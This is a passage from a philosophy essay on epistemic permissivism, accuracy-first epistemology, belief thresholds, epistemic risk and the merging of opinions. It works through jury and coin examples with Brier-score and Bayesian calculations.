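A moderate permissivist could say that a perfectly rational juror would know exactly where the edges of the permitted range are. Schultheis replies that perfect reasoners would then have many options and ordinary people fewer, the reverse of what permissivists usually want. A permissivist could also say that Matt should believe his own credence is near the middle of the range. He would then think the range runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, while Abby would think it runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Both would be wrong, and they could have predicted that this method would mislead anyone near an edge.

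The most promising reply is that Matt expects 0.3 to be the most accurate credence, and that accuracy is what he cares about. Schultheis compares him to Jill, a basketball fan who feels nearly sure that her team will come first this season. A friend whose judgement she trusts then points out that she is always too optimistic. It would be dogmatic for Jill to answer that she still expects her high credence to be the most accurate.

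But Jill has learned that her way of forming beliefs tends to produce errors in one direction, whereas Matt knows only that if he has broken a rule, he has done so by being too confident that Jones is innocent. Whether this should change his confidence depends on whether it is evidence about Jones. It is if rational credences tend to be more accurate, as Schultheis thinks. A permissivist who says that Abby's standards are rational but less reliable than Matt's has already weakened this connection between rationality and accuracy, and so can resist the argument, but this makes rationality matter less.

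### Why does the range end there?

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* challenges permissivists to explain why some evidence permits several attitudes and other evidence doesn't, and why the permitted range ends where it does. If the evidence permits credences up to 0.7, for example, they would need to explain why 0.7001 is too high. Permissivists often say that messy evidence can't determine a single credence, but their view apparently implies that it can determine the exact upper and lower limits of the permitted range.

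The paper claims that defenders of uniqueness have nothing comparable to explain, because they put every case in the same category. That seems too generous. They don't have to explain why the permitted range ends at 0.7, but if they think the only rational credence is 0.52, they have to explain why it isn't 0.53. This is Schoenfield's complaint about the elephants. Both sides need exact facts that nobody knows how to derive, and a moderate permissivist who insists on sharp edges needs two for each file instead of one. The demand for an explanation undermines the claim that permissivism is the simpler view, but it gives little reason to think uniqueness is true.

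### One juror with three options

On Schoenfield's view, Matt has no choice about what to believe, because the evidence and his standards together determine it. Jackson's 2026 chapter *The Case for Epistemic Options* defends the stronger claim that one person can have several rational options at once. On this view, Matt might be free to believe that Jones is guilty, believe that Jones is innocent, or suspend judgement.

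Jackson thinks that earlier arguments for such options apply too narrowly. In one, God promises to make it rain in Los Angeles tomorrow if you believe that it will, and to keep it dry if you believe that it won't. Either belief would be well supported once you had it, but few beliefs work like this. In another, by Blake Roeber, you walk towards a road sign that is at first too far away to read. By the end you can clearly read "Exit 31", and at some point on the way your evidence supports believing that the sign says "Exit 31" exactly as well as it supports suspending judgement. That moment soon passes, and at no point could you rationally believe that the sign says something else.

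Jackson's own first argument is that evidence is often too varied to weigh exactly. If Matt were wondering how a fair coin had landed, the evidence for heads and tails would balance perfectly, and he should suspend judgement. But the evidence about Jones includes a glove, fingerprints and conflicting testimony, and there may be no exact probability that he is guilty given that evidence. Perhaps the best we can say is that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Jackson concludes that the evidence doesn't point in any one direction, so it permits all three attitudes.

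Richard Feldman would say that Matt should suspend judgement in this case too. Jackson replies that evenly balanced evidence is different from evidence that is hard to weigh, and that Feldman's rule would leave us with very few beliefs about politics, religion or philosophy. Some people would accept that consequence. And even if Matt isn't required to suspend judgement, it doesn't follow that he is permitted to believe that Jones is guilty, since the file doesn't clearly make guilt more likely than innocence.

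The second argument starts from the common practice of believing whatever best explains the evidence. If the cookie jar is empty and your child has crumbs on his face, you conclude that he ate the cookies. Sometimes two incompatible explanations are both very good, and neither is better overall. One may be simpler while the other explains more. Jackson thinks it can then be rational to believe either.

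The obvious objection is that if two incompatible explanations are equally likely, neither can be more than 50% likely, which seems too low for belief. Jackson can answer that explanations may be good in different ways without being equally likely. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* supports this with a test from the theory of choice. As with the methods for answering a hundred questions, a small improvement may not settle which is better. If a new detail makes Abby's explanation slightly better and Matt still can't rank the two, the explanations weren't tied before. This doesn't show that Matt may believe whichever he likes, since he could also believe neither.

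Jackson accepts that choosing between such beliefs is arbitrary, but denies that this makes it irrational. When rushing out of the house, you can reasonably grab either an orange or a banana. Critics object that both fruits can be good, whereas Jones can't be both guilty and innocent. Jackson replies that in a hard case both beliefs may be equally good attempts at the truth, even though only one can be true.

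So Jackson can't answer White as Schoenfield does, by saying that Matt expects one verdict to be more reliable. But Matt still has a reason to read the file before considering a pill, because most files point clearly one way, and he has to read this one to discover that it doesn't. Once Matt has read it, Jackson should probably accept that a pill would choose between the remaining options as well as Matt could.

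### Permissivism isn't relativism

It could be an absolute fact that the file permits both Matt's credence and Abby's, just as a law can let shops open or stay closed on Sundays and still be the same law for every inspector. Anyone who thought that only one of these credences was rational would then be mistaken, whatever norms they accepted.

Relativism concerns whether a belief's rationality depends on the norms of the person assessing it, not how many attitudes those norms permit. A relativist might accept a strict norm that requires everyone who reads this file to suspend judgement. Matt and Abby are both irrational by that norm, but the relativist would add that they may be rational by somebody else's, and that neither norm is the correct one.

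| | The norm permits one attitude | The norm permits several |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is the same for every judge | At most one juror is rational, and anyone who denies this is wrong | Both jurors can be rational, and anyone who denies this is wrong |
| The verdict depends on the judge's norm | At most one juror is rational by this judge's norm, but another judge's norm may permit both | Both jurors can be rational by this judge's norm, but another judge's norm may permit only one |

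The two views are easy to confuse because Schoenfield says that what is reasonable has to be understood relative to standards, but these are the standards of the person who holds the belief. A historian who reads the file fifty years later has to assess Matt and Abby each by their own standards, just as anyone who assesses the cook has to consider the guest's allergy. Whether Matt's standards are permissible needn't depend on the historian.

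Evaluativism doesn't settle how many attitudes are permitted either. For Field, whether to adopt a policy that gives jurors this freedom depends on which policy serves their goals.

Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, show how people can agree about much of this and still disagree about uniqueness. Schoenfield wants to explain talk about rationality without appealing to brute facts about which credences are rational. Schoenfield argues that we should all be permissivists if calling a credence rational expresses the view that it is a good way to be accurate. Nobody thinks one exact credence about whether it will rain in Honolulu a hundred years from now is the best way to be accurate.

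Horowitz and Dogramaci reply that this makes permissivism unstable. Someone whose credence is spread between 0.4 and 0.7 could settle on 0.6 for no particular reason, and would then expect 0.6 to be the most accurate. By Schoenfield's test, a case that permitted several credences now permits only one, though the evidence hasn't changed.

They give their own account of such talk, which doesn't rely on brute facts either. To call a belief rational, they say, is to plan to hold it if you have the same evidence, and to recommend that others do too. Recommending both a 40% and a 60% forecast of rain on the same evidence would be unhelpful. If everybody follows the same recommendations, they can also trust each other's testimony without checking it. If Abby reports that the file supports a guilty verdict, someone who hasn't read it can take her word, knowing they would have reached the same verdict.

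This is a good reason for a community to share one set of standards, at least when its members rely on each other's reports. But a second community could get the same benefit by sharing a different set, so the argument doesn't show which standards are rational, or that only one set is.

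## Does aiming at accuracy pick out one standard for belief?

A community may gain by sharing one set of standards, but it still has to choose which one. It could try to choose the set that makes its members' opinions most accurate. Field ranks norms by how well they serve people's goals, and nearly everyone wants to be accurate about things that matter to them. If only one standard served that goal, Matt and Abby would have a good way to settle which of them had judged the file on Jones correctly.

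Accuracy-first epistemologists try to derive all the norms of belief from the goal of accuracy. They combine a measure of accuracy with a general principle about good choices, such as not choosing an option when another is certain to turn out better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011). They then work out which opinions someone who cared only about accuracy would choose.

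### Credences that are certain to do worse

Abby measured the inaccuracy of a credence by squaring its distance from the truth. The Brier score of several credences is the sum of these squares, so a lower score is better. Meteorologists used it early on to judge weather forecasts.

Suppose one person has a credence of 0.6 that the car is outside and 0.6 that it isn't. Another person has a credence of 0.5 in each.

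| Credences | Score if the car is outside | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The second person does better whatever has happened to the car. Philosophers say that the second pair of credences *dominates* the first.

We can see why by plotting each pair of credences as a point, with the credence that the car is outside on the horizontal axis and the credence that it isn't on the vertical axis. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. From any point off this line, you can get closer to both corners by moving straight to the nearest point on the line. The squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to the line is 0.02, which is how much the first person loses. But from a point on the line between the corners,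 no move takes you closer to both.

The philosopher James Joyce published an argument of this kind in 1998, and others have since strengthened it. For any finite set of propositions, any credences that break the laws of probability are dominated by some that obey them, and credences that obey them are never dominated. So anyone who wants to be accurate has a reason to obey these laws, whatever their evidence.

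The argument is less helpful about how to repair credences that break the laws of probability. In an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Your credence in heads is 0.7, but your credence in tails is 0.6. The obvious repair is to lower your credence in tails to 0.3, but if the coin lands tails, this raises your inaccuracy score from 0.65 to 0.98. Every pair of credences that is more accurate than yours however the coin lands includes a credence in heads other than 0.7, so adopting any of them would mean ignoring the one thing you know about the coin.

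Pettigrew, a leading accuracy-first epistemologist, also defends a principle about chances that gives the right answer here. When scores are weighted by the known chances, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected score of 0.42, your original credences have 0.51, and every other pair does worse than 0.7 and 0.3. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain why we should defer to chances.

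The dominance argument also has an exception, which Joyce and Pettigrew accept, for cases where your credences affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader will make a proposition true if your credence in it is exactly 0.8 and your credence in its negation is exactly 0.1. If you have any other credences, the mind-reader will make the proposition false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The credences 0.8 and 0.1 don't add up to 1, but they score 0.05, and no other credences can score below 0.25.

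### Why square the distance?

If your credence in a proposition is *c*, the Brier inaccuracy you expect a credence of *x* to have is *c*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *c*)*x*², which simplifies to (*x* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*). Only the first term depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* = *c*. This is why Abby, whose credence was 0.7, expected 0.7 to be the most accurate.

Using the unsquared distance would be simpler. The expected inaccuracy is then *c*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *c*)*x*. For Abby this comes to 0.7 − 0.4*x*, which is 0.42 for her own credence but only 0.30 for a credence of 1. So with no new evidence, Abby would expect to become more accurate by becoming certain that Jones is guilty.

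The dominance argument also fails if inaccuracy is measured by absolute distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. Suppose they are that Ann, Bob or Cat stole the car. A credence of 1/3 in each has a total distance from the truth of 4/3, whoever did it. A credence of 0 in each has a total distance of only 1, though it means being certain that each of them is innocent when you know that one is guilty. By the Brier score, the sensible credences of 1/3 are more accurate, because they score 2/3 and the credences of 0 score 1.

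Under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but absolute distance isn't. To choose the Brier score, accuracy-first epistemologists need a reason to think it measures accuracy better than absolute distance does, other than that it gives the results they want.

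Joyce argues that any credences that obey the laws of probability could be the only rational ones to have, because you could learn that they match the objective chances. If some other credences looked at least as accurate from your point of view, you could switch to them without any new evidence. Alan Hájek objects that propositions about the chances themselves may not have chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that propositions in mathematics or ethics may not have them either.

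Robbie Williams and Pettigrew start instead from a remark by Frank Ramsey about yellow toadstools. Ramsey thought that if you must have the same confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, your confidence should generally match the proportion that are. If two out of three toadstools are unwholesome, the best single credence is 2/3 by the Brier score, but by absolute distance it is certainty that each one is unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew turn Ramsey's remark into a general test and show that, given two technical assumptions, the measures that pass are exactly the strictly proper ones. This is a better argument, because the test is plausible even to someone who hasn't yet decided whether credences should obey the laws of probability.

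### What to do with new evidence

Accuracy also bears on how people should change their minds. Suppose a juror has a credence of 0.5 that Jones is guilty and is waiting for a lab to report whether fibres from the scene match Jones's coat. The juror's credences in the four possibilities are:

| | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Innocent | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The standard rule for updating credences is conditionalization, also known as Bayes' rule. If the lab reports a match, the juror should rule out the "no match" column and keep the proportions in the other one. The new credence in guilt is then 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. If there is no match, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. Before the report arrives, the juror can compare this plan with others by their expected Brier inaccuracy:

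| Plan | Credence in guilt after a match | After no match | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Conditionalize | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| Overreact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.250 |

The juror expects overreacting to be no better than ignoring the report. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, by any strictly proper measure, people expect to be most accurate if they plan to conditionalize. Their proof assumes that people know in advance which reports they might get and that the one they get will be true.

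This settles how the juror should respond to the report given their starting credences, but not what those credences should have been. The juror thinks a match is twice as likely if Jones is guilty as if he is innocent. A second juror who agreed but started with a credence of 0.2 in guilt would end up at 0.33 after a match, and a third who started at 0.8 would end up at 0.89. All three jurors obey the laws of probability and conditionalize, as the two norms require.

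### How sure must you be to believe something?

A juror with a credence of 0.8 that Jones is guilty must still decide whether to believe it. The thousand drivers, each 95% confident that their car was where they left it, had to make the same kind of decision, and they could not settle it using either the truth norm or the norm against missing truths.

We can be more precise if we put numbers on the two outcomes. Let a true belief gain *R* points, let a false belief cost *W* points, and let suspending judgement count as 0. If your credence is *c*, the expected value of believing is *cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*. Believing is better than suspending when this is above 0:

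1. *cR* > (1 − *c*)*W*
2. *cR* + *cW* > *W*
3. *c* > *W*/(*R* + *W*)

The last line gives the belief threshold. With *R* set at 1, it depends on *W* as follows:

| Cost of a false belief | Belief threshold | Expected value of believing at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The drivers should therefore believe that their cars are where they left them if a false belief is less than 19 times as bad as a true one is good.

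In "The Will to Believe" (1897), William James held that we have two separate duties, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!", and that how we choose between them may affect our whole intellectual life. Believing everything would guarantee that we believed every truth, but to be sure of avoiding error we would have to believe nothing. James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who said that no one should ever believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought that anyone who would rather believe nothing for ever than believe a lie is only showing a private horror of being fooled.

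Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, explains how Thomas Kelly used James's idea to defend permissivism. Suppose the evidence supports exactly one credence in Jones's guilt, 0.8. A juror for whom *W* is 3 should believe that Jones is guilty, and a juror for whom *W* is 9 should suspend judgement. If both ways of caring about truth and error are reasonable, the same evidence permits two attitudes. Even if two people know that an urn holds seven purple balls and three green ones, so that the chance of drawing purple is exactly 0.7, they can have different thresholds and so differ over whether to believe that the next ball will be purple. Someone can therefore accept evidential uniqueness about credence but reject it about belief.

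If *W* were less than *R*, you could gain points overall by believing both that Jones is guilty and that he is innocent, since one of these beliefs would be true. Making *W* greater than *R* prevents this, but it doesn't prevent every inconsistency. Suppose *W* is 9 and a fair lottery has 20 tickets, one of which will win. Your credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so you should believe of each ticket that it will lose. You then have 19 true beliefs and one false one, for a total of 10 points, although your beliefs can't all be true.

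The threshold also gives no reason to treat lottery tickets differently from parked cars, since Elliot was even more confident about Stanley's ticket than the driver was about the car. Littlejohn thinks the odds alone can't justify anyone in believing that a ticket has lost. Defending that view therefore requires appealing to something besides accuracy, such as knowledge.

### Two goals but one credence

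Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, argues against the idea that James's two goals affect credences as well. On this idea, someone keen to believe truths might risk a credence near 1, while someone who fears error stays closer to 0.5. Horowitz finds suggestions of this kind in several philosophers, including Kelly and Field.

Horowitz compares ordering food with forming credences. At a diner, you like salty food and I like sweet food, so you should order the fries and I should order the ice cream. We each understand the other's choice, and if we swapped tastes, we should swap orders too. Before an election, we have the same evidence about whether the Democrat will win. My credence is 0.7 and I care more about believing truths, while yours is 0.6 and you care more about avoiding errors. Horowitz argues that what we each value can explain our orders but not these credences.

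Suppose you and I measure accuracy by different scoring rules, both strictly proper. If my credence is 0.7, I expect it to be more accurate than any other credence, whichever of the two rules I use. By either rule, we also expect conditionalizing to be the most accurate way to update, so our credences after seeing the evidence depend only on that evidence and on our priors, the credences we started with. If we see the same evidence and end up with different credences, the difference comes from our priors, not from our scoring rules.

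The choice between strictly proper rules can matter in unusual cases. In one of Sarah Moss's examples, an evil scientist is about to change your credence in a proposition from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you choose which. By the Brier score, you expect these to be equally inaccurate, at 0.22 each. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, measures inaccuracy as the negative logarithm of your credence in whichever of the proposition and its negation is true. By this rule, you expect 0.6 to be slightly better, with an inaccuracy of 0.632 compared with 0.639 for 0.8. But when nobody is forcing you to change your credence, you can keep 0.7, which has the lowest expected inaccuracy by both rules. Horowitz concludes that such cases can't explain ordinary disagreements like the one about the election.

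A defender of James could give up strict propriety and let you conditionalize on the polls, then raise or lower your credence to suit your taste for risk. But you might then have a credence of 0.7 while expecting 0.9 to be more accurate. Horowitz compares this to David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also recommends trusting a rival magazine, which recommends a different one. You can't follow both recommendations. Adjusting your credence this way also looks like going beyond the evidence, and most permissivists want to claim only that people can reasonably interpret the evidence in different ways.

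Perhaps our priors reflect our values. I thought that trends in the polls usually persist, and you thought that a lot can change in six months. Horowitz replies that these are just more opinions about what is likely to happen. If both opinions are rational, permissivism is true, but we have assumed that they are rational rather than derived it from James's goals.

This also limits what Field can say. A person's goals can determine how to rank methods that sometimes give no answer, as in the example of the hundred questions, and can determine the threshold for belief. But if people measure accuracy by strictly proper rules, differences in their goals don't explain differences in their credences.

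### Choosing a prior without any evidence

Pettigrew accepts Horowitz's argument but thinks that Horowitz looks for attitudes to risk in the wrong place. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* illustrates the alternative with a bet. You have £40, and someone offers to pay you £100 if a fair coin lands heads, in return for £30 now. You refuse. You might be choosing the option with the highest expected value, while valuing an extra pound much less when you are rich than when you are poor. Or you might be using a different decision rule, such as always choosing the option with the best worst case, which here is £40 if you refuse and £10 if you accept.

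Horowitz's argument concerns how people value accuracy. Pettigrew instead puts attitudes to risk into the decision rule that people use to choose their priors. Someone choosing a prior can't pick the one with the highest expected accuracy, because they would already need credences to calculate an expectation. They need a rule that works without probabilities, and reasonable people may prefer different rules.

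The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed one such rule. For each option, you look only at the best and worst cases. You give the best case a weight between 0 and 1 and the worst case the remaining weight, then choose the option with the highest weighted average. People who like risk put more weight on the best case.

Suppose you have no evidence about a proposition and are choosing your credence in it. If you choose 0.7, your inaccuracy is 0.3², or 0.09, if the proposition is true (the best case) and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is false (the worst case). If you choose 0.3, the best case is that the proposition is false, but the best-case and worst-case inaccuracies are the same.

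| Credence | Best case | Worst case | Average with weight 0.7 on the best case | Average with weight 0.3 on the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

With a weight of 0.7 on the best case, the average reaches its lowest value, 0.21, at both 0.7 and 0.3, so you may choose either. With a weight of 0.5 or less, any move away from 0.5 raises the average, so you must choose 0.5.

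So people with different attitudes to risk can rationally have different priors, and somebody who likes risk can have more than one rational prior to choose from. Once you have chosen 0.7, you will expect it to be more accurate than 0.3, as Horowitz says, but you didn't expect that when you chose it.

Pettigrew generalises Hurwicz's rule by giving a weight to every case from best to worst. If there are three possibilities and your weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, you may assign those numbers to the possibilities as credences in any order, so six priors are permissible. For any prior that obeys the laws of probability, some set of weights permits it. Pettigrew suspects that extreme weights are irrational. For example, it seems mad to turn down a guaranteed 999,998 for a prize of 1,000,000 in one case out of three and nothing in the other two. But Pettigrew knows of no argument that shows which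 weights are too extreme.

Using this rule repeatedly can leave people worse off whatever happens, however. Suppose you put a weight of 0.7 on the best case, and someone offers you either 6 points for certain or 10 points if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. You value the gamble at 7 and take it. You are then offered either 6 points for certain or 10 points if it doesn't rain and nothing if it does, and you take that gamble too. You end up with 10 points whatever the weather, when taking the certain points both times would have given you 12. Pettigrew concludes that we should use the rule only once, to choose all our priors together, and use expected accuracy after that. This avoids the problem, but it makes attitudes to risk much less like ordinary tastes, since we would use them only once. As Horowitz observes of an earlier version of the view, practical values influence people's choices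 throughout their lives.

### Seventeen green birds

Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, describes someone stranded on an island where the first 17 birds they see are all green. This person should be fairly confident that the next bird will be green too. But suppose they are averse to risk and so began with the same credence in every possible sequence of colours. If we assume for simplicity that birds there can only be green or blue, two sequences of 18 remain possible after 17 green birds, one ending in green and the other in blue. Conditionalizing keeps the person's credences in these two sequences equal, so their credence that the next bird will be green is still 0.5. It stays at 0.5 however many green birds they see, so they never learn to expect another.

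People who like risk can do better, because they may have a prior that favours regular patterns. But Hurwicz's rule doesn't depend on *which* possibilities get the high credences, so these people may equally have a prior on which seeing 17 green birds makes it very likely that the next will be blue. Pettigrew finds it compelling to treat all possibilities alike before there is any evidence. Schwarz thinks this is the theory's mistake, because a rational person gives less weight to bizarre possibilities from the start.

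According to Babic's (2025) review of the published book, Pettigrew concedes that some permissible priors are bad for learning but replies that rationality doesn't require anyone to have them. This is true of people in general, but not of someone who is averse to risk, since Pettigrew's theory allows them only the uniform prior, which is one of the bad ones. Pettigrew also considers requiring priors to match known chances. Schwarz answers that this helps with balls drawn from an urn, but people also have to learn from experience when they know nothing about the chances.

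A related worry is that someone who starts out nearly certain of a conspiracy theory may still be nearly certain after conditionalizing on a lot of contrary evidence. Pettigrew suggests that the problem may be how the person acts on the belief. Babic finds this sensible but wants to hear more about what is wrong with the belief itself. If nothing is wrong with it as long as the person's credences are coherent, then accuracy helps much less than we hoped in deciding who judged the file on Jones correctly.

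Babic also doubts that Pettigrew's theory can guide anyone, because people can't choose what to believe the way they choose a meal. Babic prefers to use risk to describe credences rather than to select them. By the Brier score, a credence of 0.9 in a proposition is risky because its inaccuracy will be 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a credence of 0.5 carries no risk because its inaccuracy will be 0.25 either way. We can compare credences this way without assuming that anyone chose them.

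If people *could* choose their priors, someone with a weight of 0.7 on the best case might switch their credence from 0.7 to 0.3 without any new evidence, as if they had swallowed one of White's pills. Pettigrew replies that this is irrational if the person is updating their old credences, since they haven't conditionalized, but neither rational nor irrational if they have stopped treating those credences as having any authority and are starting from scratch. Babic finds it hard to tell these two cases apart, and it is hard to see what would distinguish them except how the person describes what they did.

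In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz suggests starting from a range of reasonable ways to measure what the evidence supports, all of which give low credence to sceptical possibilities. This would rule out the strange priors about birds because they are unreasonable, not because someone who cares only about accuracy would avoid them.

### Whose threshold?

Given a strictly proper measure of accuracy, the aim of accuracy supports the laws of probability and conditionalization for everyone. It leaves open which of these measures to use, which prior to start from, and how bad a false belief is compared with no belief. People have to settle these questions in some other way, and they may settle them differently.

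In the earlier example, the driver's credence that the car is outside is 0.9999. With *R* set at 1, the driver should believe that it is there as long as *W* is below 9,999. The friend at breakfast would surely set *W* lower than that for a false belief about a parked car. The lawyer, who has seen people go to prison because of false beliefs, might set *W* at 20,000, which makes the threshold 0.99995. The friend and the lawyer can therefore agree about the driver's credence and the formula but disagree about whether the driver should believe the car is outside.

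If the driver's way of weighing truth against error sets the threshold, the lawyer should admit that the belief was fine. The threshold then varies between believers but is the same for every judge. If the judge's way sets it, the result is a form of norm-relativism about belief. And if there is a fact about how bad it is to be wrong about where a car is, the driver, the lawyer or both may have made a mistake. The formula works equally well with any of these values of *W*.

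## Do people who start from different standards come to agree?

Three jurors in the earlier example agreed that a fibre match was twice as likely if Jones was guilty than if he was innocent, but they ended up far apart because they started from different credences. Suppose they hear ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the match and all pointing to guilt. The juror who started at 0.2 would then be at 0.996, and the one who started at 0.8 would be at 0.9998. If evidence always brought people together like this, it would hardly matter that they can rationally choose different priors. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, quote Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who in 1963 thought this convergence was one reason people call empirical research objective.

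### Two people and a coin

Two people watch tosses of a coin whose bias they don't know. One has a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, and the other has a Beta(9,1) prior, which strongly favours heads. According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, someone with a Beta(α, β) prior who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should expect heads next time with probability (α + *k*)/(α + β + *n*). The prior has the same effect on this probability as α heads and β tails seen before the first toss.

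Suppose half the tosses land heads. The last column adds a third person, who also starts at 0.90 but is much surer of it.

| Tosses so far | Beta(1,1) | Beta(9,1) | Beta(900,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.504 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After a thousand tosses, the first two people nearly agree, but the third is only as close to them as the second was to the first after ten. Larger numbers would make the third person slower still. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz points out in *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) that for any finite amount of evidence, some prior is biased enough to prevent learning from it. So no finite number of tosses guarantees that everybody will agree.

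### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that covers far more than coins. Suppose two people conditionalize on the same endless stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they are interested in. If the second person gives positive probability to everything the first does, the first must give probability 1 to their opinions merging. If the reverse is also true, both must give probability 1 to this.

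Two people's credences about the future merge when the largest gap between them, on any question, shrinks towards zero. This is a strong requirement. QuantEcon simulated two people with opposite priors, Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1), watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their credences about the next toss differed by about 0.01. But on some questions about the whole future, such as whether more than about 64% of all tosses will land heads, they still differed by 0.23.

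The condition about what people rule out matters too. Suppose one person starts out certain that the coin doesn't favour heads, and treats every bias from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the person with the Beta(1,1) prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.70, while this person gives it just under 0.50 and can never go above 0.50. Before the tosses, the person who ruled out a bias towards heads was sure that the two would come to agree, but the person with the Beta(1,1) prior gave this a probability of only one half. Nielsen and Stewart prove that the person with the Beta(1,1) prior should give the other half to the worst outcome, in which there is always some question on which the two disagree almost completely.

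Even rational people rule some things out, because with infinitely many possibilities they can't avoid giving some of them probability zero. The Beta(1,1) prior, for example, gives probability zero to every exact value of the coin's bias, including 0.65. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality doesn't require people to meet the theorem's condition, since being rational doesn't settle whose list of possibilities to match. They also think people must already agree on a great deal to meet the condition, which seems right to me.

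Even when the condition holds, "probability 1" is the probability assigned by the people concerned. A related theorem says that people who conditionalize must be certain that their opinions will converge to the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers this an embarrassment because it requires a kind of arrogance. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that it is required only of those who accept countable additivity. This is a rule about adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities, and some philosophers reject it.

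### Evidence that drives people apart

In the short run, shared evidence can make a disagreement worse. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two parties each hold a primary between two candidates. One polling expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning the election, and another gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first party's nominee is the candidate whom the first expert considers the weakest of the four and the second expert considers the strongest. Both experts conditionalize perfectly on the results, and the first's credence that the party will win falls to 33% while the second's rises to 67%.

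The theorem also requires people to learn the same things. The aunt who trusts her dreams might meet this requirement if she conditionalizes on having dreamed that the car was gone. But if she conditionalizes on the car being gone, as though she had seen the empty space, she and her neighbours learn different things and the theorem doesn't apply. Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015) extends the theorem to some cases in which people are unsure of their evidence, but they still have to update on the same information.

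Merging wouldn't help the friend and the lawyer at all, since they disagree about the belief threshold and not about the credence.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past evidence settles little by itself. In Schurz's version, something is grue if it is green before some future time, say midnight on New Year's Eve, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well.

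Suppose one jeweller has a credence of 0.99 that all emeralds are green and 0.01 that all are grue, and another has the reverse credences. Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined this year will be green, so conditionalizing on a million green emeralds doesn't change either jeweller's credences. On New Year's Eve, one is 99% confident that tomorrow's emerald will be green, and the other is 99% confident that it will be blue.

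They will agree the next day, when they look at an emerald, so this is not a counterexample to Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. But the evidence they had beforehand didn't help them make the prediction. And if the emerald is green, someone can define a new word like "grue" with a later date.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, because its definition mentions a date, only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue before midnight and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before midnight and bleen afterwards, and would think *our* word was the artificial one. Like almost everyone, I'd still bet on green. But the emeralds seen so far fit both hypotheses equally well, so they can't make green the better bet. The preference for green has to be part of the standard we bring to them.

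### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s for machine learning, extend this point to every method of prediction. Suppose someone has seen three green emeralds and will see two more, each either green or blue. One method predicts the colour that has been more common so far, and a perverse method predicts the rarer one. The table shows how many predictions each method gets right.

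| The next two emeralds | Predict the commoner colour | Predict the rarer colour |
|---|---|---|
| green, green | 2 | 0 |
| green, blue | 1 | 1 |
| blue, green | 1 | 1 |
| blue, blue | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other method also averages 1, because each emerald has the colour the method predicts in half of the possible futures. The general theorem is that every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, if predictions count only as right or wrong and we average uniformly over all possible worlds. This includes methods for choosing methods. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who have the same favourite algorithms but different ways of choosing between them, and concludes that before making any assumptions, we have no reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

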